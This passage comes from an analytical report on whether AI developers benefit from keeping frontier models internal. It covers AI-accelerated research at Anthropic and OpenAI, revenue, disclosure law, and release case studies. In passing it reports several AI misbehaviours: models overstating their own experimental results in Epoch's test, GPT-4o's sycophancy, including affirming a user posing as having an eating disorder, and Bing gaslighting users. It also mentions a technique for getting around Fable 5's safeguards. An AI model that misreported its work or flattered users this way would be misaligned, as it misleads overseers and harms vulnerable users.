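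These interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of what companies will do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may take automated research more seriously than the rest. In the same study, a larger number, 17 of 25, expected companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced systems for themselves. The two counts are compatible, since a company can keep more systems for itself and still eventually release its research models.

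### Why more code does not mean faster research

Anthropic has published the most figures about its own use of AI. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing puts the third-quarter figure at over 45 times.

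The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of how fast its research is moving. By that measure, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times faster between spring and summer. The two counts may not use the same definitions, but no other evidence suggests a jump of that size. Code has become easier to produce everywhere. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, recorded about one billion changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026.

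Much of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic didn't save four years of an engineer's time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that AI could write 90% of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive.

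Coding is also only one part of research. Suppose it takes 40% of a project's time, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 64% of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

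Research also needs experiments, which take chips and time no matter how quickly people work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in an earlier staff survey, and recommended larger samples and more finely graded answers.

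Even if a model truly made researchers four times as productive, AI progress would speed up by less than four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate.

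Another widely reported figure is that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, September 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they put the share for February at under 1%. A rise that steep probably reflects a real change in how the staff work. But the share of tasks Claude led doesn't measure how fast the research went, and those tasks may have been the easier ones.

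### Evidence that research itself has sped up

METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. It reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

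METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. According to Globaia, METR found that AI mostly helps researchers and cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The drop to 1.4 could mean that Anthropic has gained more from AI than its rivals have. It could also mean that Anthropic was catching up, and so improving faster than the frontier whatever tools it used. Its best released model was almost two months behind the frontier in April.

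Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could help other developers go faster. The company had also been more definite in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an August report in which Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled its speed of research. In the private version, its central estimate was just under a twofold speedup, and it thought a larger one was plausible, including one above twofold.

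The distinction matters because, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic thinks self-improving AI may become a concern when the pace doubles. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's warning threshold in July.

OpenAI's figures also suggest a change. In November 2026 it published a record of its models' pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. The record doesn't show how much of the change came from AI, since more chips, better data or a good human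 idea would also lower the loss. It also doesn't follow that research is seven times faster because the loss is falling seven times faster.

### What AI still does badly

Direct tests of AI as a researcher give mixed results. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method.

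In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Anthropic's own trial had a very different result. Teams of Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model's performance after training on the weak model's answers was the lower limit, and its performance after training on correct answers was the upper limit. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between these limits in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

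People had chosen the problem and the scoring for Anthropic's agents, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Epoch's task also had a clear score, so easy scoring cannot be the whole explanation. The human baselines differed too, since Epoch compared its models with a finished method and Anthropic compared its agents with a week's work by two people.

Choosing what to do next is harder for AI than carrying out a plan. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and had its models propose a next step instead. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the work, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic picked the cases by how well the researcher chose,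 so neither figure measures how the model compares with researchers overall.

This fits METR's finding that AI speeds up researchers more than it replaces them. Internal use already helps companies, but so far the models seem like a good set of tools, far from the millions of extra researchers in Stix and colleagues' argument. The tests by Epoch and Kirgis's team may understate what companies' models can do, because the best internal models can be months ahead of those on sale.

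### How far ahead the unreleased models are

The table estimates the gap between internal and public models from cases where both dates are known. Each gap runs from the first sign of the internal model to the first public model of roughly the same ability, whoever made it.

| Internal model | Date | Comparable public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Anthropic chatbot | May 2022 | OpenAI's ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | About 6 months |
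| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2022 | GPT-4 itself, March 2023 | About 6 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, 27 November 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 3.4 months |

The entry for the early chatbot depends on one Anthropic employee's remark to a journalist, which Stix and colleagues cite. The olympiad gap is probably too long, because it ends with the first model that anyone could download. The gap for Mythos Preview is only two months if OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, counts as comparable, as CAISI's tests suggest it should.

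A reasonable estimate is that frontier models stay inside the company for two to six months before release. Some narrower tools have stayed inside for longer. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, in late 2022 and did not show it to the public until early 2024. It used the delay partly for safety work. Because a voice model does not speed up research, the delay is weak evidence about hidden leads.

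The table probably makes the gap look shorter than it is, because it cannot include models that are still secret. OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results have no end date yet, and it will take some time to learn when the public gets a model that could have produced them. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. On 4 December, it published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

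Anthropic has disclosed an internal model that it has no plan to release. The model appeared to be more powerful than the company's best product, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic is hiding a model that makes its researchers unnecessary.

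Rivals hold models back too, so only the difference between the leader's delay and theirs adds to the leads measured on public benchmarks.

### How much a hidden model adds to a lead

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but a lead is measured against rivals, who also have good AI tools and may be buying them from the leader. The benefit of keeping a model secret is therefore only how much more it helps research than the best alternative available to rivals.

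Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the pace of research before AI began to help was 1, and the tools available to rivals raise their pace to 1.7. The leader uses a better model in secret for four months. If that model raises the leader's pace to 2, the leader does eight months of research at the pre-AI pace in that time and each rival does 6.8, so the leader gains 1.2 months of pre-AI research by keeping the model secret.

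| Leader's pace with the secret model | Extra research after four months, at the old pace | Time the rival needs to cover it with its own tools | Time it needs with tools as good as the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 months | 0.7 months | 0.6 months |
| 3 | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 1.7 months |
| 5 | 13.2 months | 7.8 months | 2.6 months |

At a pace of 2, close to METR's estimate, four months of secret use lengthens the lead by about three weeks. A pace of 5 would lengthen it by nearly eight months if the rival kept its old tools. If the rival then got equally good ones, it could do those eight months of work in under three. Kokotajlo withdrew his argument because the lead shrinks in this way.

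The case for internal-only use is therefore fairly weak with today's models, but it could become strong quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further. If research does keep speeding up, a developer might gain more from each month of secrecy than it lost in sales. The example also assumes that none of the leader's new discoveries leak, though faster research gives departing staff more to take with them.

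### What internal use cannot supply

Revenue is the most obvious omission. A company that sells its second-best model and keeps the best for itself, as Anthropic was doing in August 2026, loses only the extra sales the best model would have brought. That loss stays small as long as the second-best model is competitive. Once a rival releases a better one, customers start to leave, and the company has to choose between keeping its best model secret and protecting the income that pays for its chips.

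Safe Superintelligence avoids the choice by relying on investors. It raised billions of dollars in its first year, a lot for a company with no product to sell but much less than the $20 billion a year that the start-up founder thought the leading companies need.

**Varied feedback** is harder to get from internal use. A company's own staff can test a model thoroughly on software and AI research, but they will find few of the mistakes that a nurse or a tax accountant would notice right away. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that developers have far less expertise in every field other than AI, which gives them a strong incentive to trade with the rest of the world. Stix and colleagues add that models for outside customers are usually tested more and get feedback from a wider range of users, while a company may discover an internal model's flaws only after something has gone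 wrong.

Large companies can get some of this variety internally. Meta used a language model called TestGen-LLM to improve the software tests for Instagram and Facebook without selling it. Feedback from users such as nurses hardly matters for a model meant only to speed up AI research. But a developer that eventually wants to sell its model will still have a lot to learn after launch, despite months of internal use.

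**Outside trust** depends on outsiders being able to check the company's claims. When a model is on sale, thousands of people can do so. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, yet it could not use the company's systems and unreleased models without restriction, or publish much of its best evidence. Investors who put money into a hidden model must rely even more on the developer's word. A model that overstates its own results, as both models did in Epoch's experiment, can also mislead the staff who depend on it.

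### What developers must disclose

Some new rules apply to models that a company never releases. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of how they have assessed the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within a day if someone is in imminent danger.

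Kwon and Casper find large gaps in both laws. Developers must review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. New York requires large developers to register but not to list their internal models. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, but they don't have to give regulators a detailed report on its capabilities until they put it on the market.

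Developers give up very little secrecy by meeting these duties. The quarterly summaries are confidential, though officials may pass them to other parts of government, where more people could leak them. The two states require public reports only when a developer gives an outsider access to a model, so a developer that keeps its best model inside the company can publish less about it. Rivals know of Anthropic's Model 2 because the company described it in a public risk report. Mowshowitz notes that the report contained a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

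## Case reports: what holding a model back has gained and cost

Since 2019, developers have held back several finished models long enough for outsiders to see what rivals did in the meantime. Delay seems to have done the most harm to Google, which had a capable chatbot well over a year before ChatGPT appeared.

### Google before ChatGPT

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. Two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had wanted to open their chatbot to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. In August 2022 Google began letting some people try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

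OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. According to CNBC, Google's leaders told staff in December that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot made things up. Google still opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public by the following March.

Google has been slow to win over the users it missed. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, while Google reported 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app, Bard's successor. Google also reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and bring both engineers back. But its main business hardly suffered, with search revenue rising from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024.

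By 2026, Google had fully recovered as a model builder and was trading first place with OpenAI on Epoch's scores. It also profits from the growth of Anthropic, a competitor, as an investor and one of the company's three main cloud suppliers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Google's caution about releasing LaMDA did little to protect its technical lead. It published papers on the model, as it had on the transformer, so competitors could learn from its work even though customers couldn't use the model. But LaMDA might not have been as popular as ChatGPT. Few outsiders tried it, and an embarrassing launch in 2021 could have made Google even more cautious.

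### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. In August, two graduates recreated the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. That same month, the chip maker Nvidia described a model of similar design that was more than five times as large. OpenAI released its largest version on 5 November.

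Rivals narrowed the gap quickly because OpenAI had published GPT-2's design, described its training data, and withheld little except the weights. The delay gave researchers nine months to look for misuse, and OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of any. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it lost no sales by waiting.

The case of GPT-4 was very different. OpenAI spent about six months testing the model and training it to refuse harmful requests before releasing it on 14 March 2023. One of the first rival models to match it, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, was released in March 2024, about a year and a half after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. This time OpenAI had published nothing about the method, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the training cost more than $100 million.

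OpenAI also lost few customers by waiting, because its second-best model was already better than anything its competitors were offering the public. It launched ChatGPT on an older model while GPT-4 was still unreleased, and ChatGPT became the world's most popular chatbot.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented delay so far, and the main events took place within eight months.

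| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos Preview |
| March | A data leak reveals that the model exists |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 organisations access |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, goes on general sale |
| 12 June | A US government order forces Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
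| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| July | OpenAI puts GPT-5.6 on general sale |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals |

The model's existence stayed secret for about a month, until it leaked and Fortune (2026) reported on it in March. The model's outputs were better protected, but Anthropic did not try very hard to keep the model away from competitors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the launch partners, and all four build AI models. Anthropic gave them access for defensive security work, and its choice of partners supports its claim that safety was the main reason for the restriction.

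**How far ahead the model was.** In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into one score and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the tests measured how well a model *exploits* software flaws (turns them into working attacks) rather than how well it finds them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

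Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in exploitation was therefore nearer four months than seven, and even that is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Some early comparisons showed no lead. Epoch attributed this partly to tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5, and partly to tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The British government's testers at AISI also found a clear improvement, with the largest gains in simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

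Defenders had about nine weeks with Mythos Preview before anyone could buy a model like it, and some partners had started several weeks before the announcement. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and another in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

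Epoch found that 21 large organisations publicly recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of one kind of security testing in under three weeks.

However, it is unclear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much running them. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software that moves data over the internet, had already used several AI tools. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

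Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. A longer restriction would have given the people fixing them more time, while a better model would mainly have given them more flaws to fix. The partners also used Mythos Preview to write repairs, so the model helped somewhat with fixing flaws as well as finding them.

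**When rivals caught up.** Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than six weeks later, on 12 July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, called OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". He was judging the model overall, not testing its hacking ability. By his assessment, OpenAI was about four and a half months behind Anthropic's first internal use and three months behind the April announcement.

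OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 to a few partners by the end of June, less than three weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. That was too little time to train a new model on Fable 5's answers, which is also why Fable 5 can have contributed little to Kimi K3. OpenAI probably developed GPT-5.6 through its own work, though the April announcement may have sped it up. If so, hiding Mythos Preview's outputs even longer would not have kept Anthropic ahead.

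The restriction did not visibly reduce Anthropic's income from general customers. The company collected $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to figures that *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) took from its stock-market filing and press reports. In April, the month it announced the restriction, Anthropic overtook OpenAI among American businesses that use Ramp, a payments company, with 34.4% of them paying Anthropic and 32.3% paying OpenAI (Latin Post, *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time*, 2026).

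Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos Preview on sale, but Anthropic may not have had the chips to serve it. When Fable 5 came out, the company planned to include it in subscriptions only briefly, and Willison writes that the original reason was a shortage of computing power. A company that already sells all its computing capacity gives up little revenue by keeping an expensive model off the market.

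Fable 5 went on sale 33 days before Willison judged that OpenAI had caught up, but the government's order kept it off the market for 19 of those days. That left Anthropic about two weeks as the only company with a model of this class on general sale, though it had been using such models itself since February.

Those two weeks were too short for Anthropic to keep its pricing plan. It had intended to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 from late June but postponed the change more than once. On 18 July it announced that its more expensive subscriptions would include the model permanently, within limits. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes this to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol. With a few more months alone on the market, Anthropic could probably have kept the extra charge.

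### Nineteen days off the market

The US government's order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique exposed only minor flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find.

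The government eased the order for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

This interruption is a better test than the other delays in two respects. Anthropic did not choose when it happened, and its other models stayed on sale. Any sudden loss of revenue would therefore reflect only the absence of the best models, and the revenue figures show no such loss.

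| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Fable 5 on general sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | No |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 147% | About three days |
| Third | $16.8 billion | 45% | From the first day |

Growth slowed in the third quarter, but nearly all of the interruption came in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. The order could explain the slowdown only if customers left later because they no longer trusted Anthropic to keep its models available. Mowshowitz (2026) offers other explanations in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, including the poor reception of several Claude Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI and a possible summer lull. Williams adds that demand may be close to saturation.

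A rough calculation suggests why the loss was hard to see. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $2.4 billion over 19 days. In July, according to Willison, Fable 5 ranked third in Ramp's breakdown of businesses' spending on Anthropic models, behind one with an 8.3% share. If Fable 5's share would also have been no higher than 8.3% in June, Anthropic lost at most about $200 million, less than 2% of the quarter's revenue.

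The real loss was probably smaller, since many customers would have switched to another Claude model. Subscribers were also due to get Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. But Ramp's customers may not be typical, and demand for a new model might have been higher in June if the government had not interrupted it.

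Customers did not leave in large numbers either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of American businesses on its platform paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. The share had risen by about four points a month between April and June, so adoption did slow after the interruption. But OpenAI also did badly on this measure in July, so it is unlikely that many businesses switched to it from Anthropic.

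The Department of War said publicly that weekend that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). But its dispute with Anthropic had begun months earlier, so the June order did not cause that loss.

Rivals were badly placed to take advantage of the interruption. OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June launch, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). A customer who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could not buy something better. An interruption of the same length a month later, with GPT-5.6 on general sale, might have done Anthropic far more harm.

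Investors had more reason to worry than customers did. In FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), one forecaster left the central estimate of Anthropic's future revenue unchanged after the order, but cut the low end of the range for the company's stock-market value from $750 billion to $627 billion. The low end recovered to about $720 billion when the government lifted the order. Anthropic's share offering went ahead in November, four weeks earlier than the forecaster had expected.

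Some harm may outlast the interruption. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government could do the same again and that such measures could damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies must list such risks, so the warning is not evidence that the damage occurred.

### From release to revenue to chips

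Sytsma's model depends on a leader turning income into hardware and hardware into better technology. Anthropic's filing, made public on 26 October 2026, provides a partial check on this process for one company.

The first link, from release to revenue, is plausible but only loosely documented. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic had 950 business customers worth over $100,000 a year in September 2025 and later reported 11,900. Those customers were buying released models, but the published figures do not break down revenue by model. OpenAI is a clearer example. Its annualised revenue rose 35% in part of one quarter, to more than $40 billion, and the report that Willison quotes attributes the rise to the launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

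The link from revenue to computing power is much better documented. Anthropic's revenue now more than covers its computing costs. In the second quarter, it spent $5.6 billion on computing and earned about $2.08 for every dollar spent, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025.

They do not yet pay for the chips Anthropic has ordered. Forlini puts those commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, which is more than eight years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though some of the contracts run for up to 20 years. Tully estimates $630 billion and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion, presumably because they count different contracts.

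So far, investors have supplied most of the money for expansion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May, more than 16 times the $3.9 billion in cash its operations produced in the first half of the year. Investors pay for expected revenue, so a developer that has shown it can sell its models can raise far more than it has earned, which strengthens the case for releasing models.

The filing's only evidence for the last link, from computing power to better models, is Anthropic's own statement that its ability to build frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". That is surely true, but the filing does not measure how much a given amount of spending improves the next model. Not all the chips go to research, either. When Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its subscriptions, Willison wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training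 to serve the extra demand.

Much of the money also ends up with competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic while developing their own models, and Anthropic has agreed to deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to the filing, the big cloud companies could put their own needs first and learn about Anthropic's business from its orders. Some of Anthropic's income therefore pays for rivals' data centres, which is another reason to expect a weaker hardware loop between companies.

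These contracts will make it harder for Anthropic to hold back a model as long as it held back Mythos Preview. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the commitments by value, while Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time.

### The problem of cause, and late releases in Europe

None of these cases can prove what delay does to a lead. Developers held back GPT-4 and Mythos Preview partly because both were unusually capable, and rivals take longer to match such models even when they aren't delayed. Comparing them with models that went on sale immediately would therefore make delay look more protective than it is. LaMDA makes delay look more harmful than it is, because people remember the case only because ChatGPT succeeded. If ChatGPT had flopped, few would now think of Google's caution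 as a mistake.

Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned by selling Mythos Preview in April, or how many attacks criminals would have carried out with it. The June 2026 order partly avoids this problem because Anthropic did not choose the date, but it was a single interruption of less than three weeks.

Comparing the same model in two places would be more informative, and developers have often released models in the United States before Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in Britain. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

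GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Most of the regulatory problems came from data-protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data, and models that handle images, sound or video faced more obstacles than text-only models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. GovAI inferred the reasons from public sources, and a company may blame regulation when its product was not ready.

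These delays rarely kept the best model from Europeans. Britain never waited for a top-ranked model. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was top-ranked, but European programmers could build on the model from the first day.

GovAI did not measure how the delays affected sales or European competitors, but its list of dates would be a good starting point for a study that did. Such a study could estimate the sales a company loses by launching late, but it would reveal little about secrecy, because a rival can study a model as soon as it is on sale in the United States.

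GovAI found no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 that reached the EU or Britain late. But companies gave several models, including Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national-security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than Europe's own regulations.

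## Case reports: what early release has cost

A developer whose launch goes wrong can lose trust, market value or a court case, besides giving rivals outputs to copy. The launch can also harm people who had no say in the decision, from users who get bad advice to victims of misuse. Harm to the developer and harm to others don't always occur together. A mistake in an advertisement helped take $100 billion off Google's market value but hurt hardly anyone else, while a Grok feature harmed huge numbers of strangers and its developer remained free to keep releasing models.

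### Galactica and Bard

On 15 November 2022 Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists. Meta took it down after three days of intense criticism, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Galactica wrote fluent scientific prose, but much of it was false. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called it "alarmingly plausible nonsense".

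Meta withdrew only the demonstration. Meta AI (2022) offers the weights in five sizes, the largest with 120 billion parameters, so anyone could still use them to produce fake papers.

Meta probably did not need more time before releasing Galactica. Researchers had already documented that language models state falsehoods as facts, and Meta released the demonstration anyway. Less than two weeks after Meta closed it, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which also made things up but became a huge success. Meta may have suffered more because it had offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge. The damage was brief, and three months later Meta released Llama, which many other developers built on.

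Google's trouble with its chatbot Bard began while only specialist testers could use it (IOL's *Google's parent company loses more than $100 billion* (2023)). Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken years earlier. On 8 February, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value, and its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day (Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after AI Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023)).

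The error can't explain the whole $100 billion fall. Reuters also blamed a company event that failed to impress, and investors already feared that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, so some of the loss came from being late. By May the shares had risen above their price before the announcement. Google needed a fact-check more than a longer test, because anyone who looked up the answer would have caught the mistake in minutes.

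### Bing and GPT-4o

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot the day after Google announced Bard, and the chatbot's fault was much harder to find than Bard's. Microsoft (2023) said it had worked with GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, for months. Selected users in more than 169 countries tried it in the first week, and 71% of the ratings they gave its answers were positive. But Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or pick up a user's tone in ways the company hadn't intended. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* noted that users had shared examples ranging from gaslighting to accidental racism.

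Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It began changing the limits within five days, and by 8 March they were 10 and 120, according to Digital Trends (2023).

Longer testing could have caught the fault only if testers had talked to Bing for as long and as idly as some users did. Microsoft found that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and admitted that it hadn't fully foreseen people using the chatbot for entertainment. Small tests also often miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it in a thousand conversations, but it will appear about 100 times in a million public ones.

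The GPT-4o case was different because some of OpenAI's testers had noticed something was wrong. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time (Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025)).

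OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. The new version did well in automatic tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who tried it with those of other users. None of these tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the old version the next day.

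A longer trial would probably have produced more misleading approval, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI overruled a useful warning, and later promised to block launches over such behaviour even when the measurements look good. The update did OpenAI no visible commercial harm, since ChatGPT kept gaining users that year, but nobody has measured how much it harmed users.

### Grok, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

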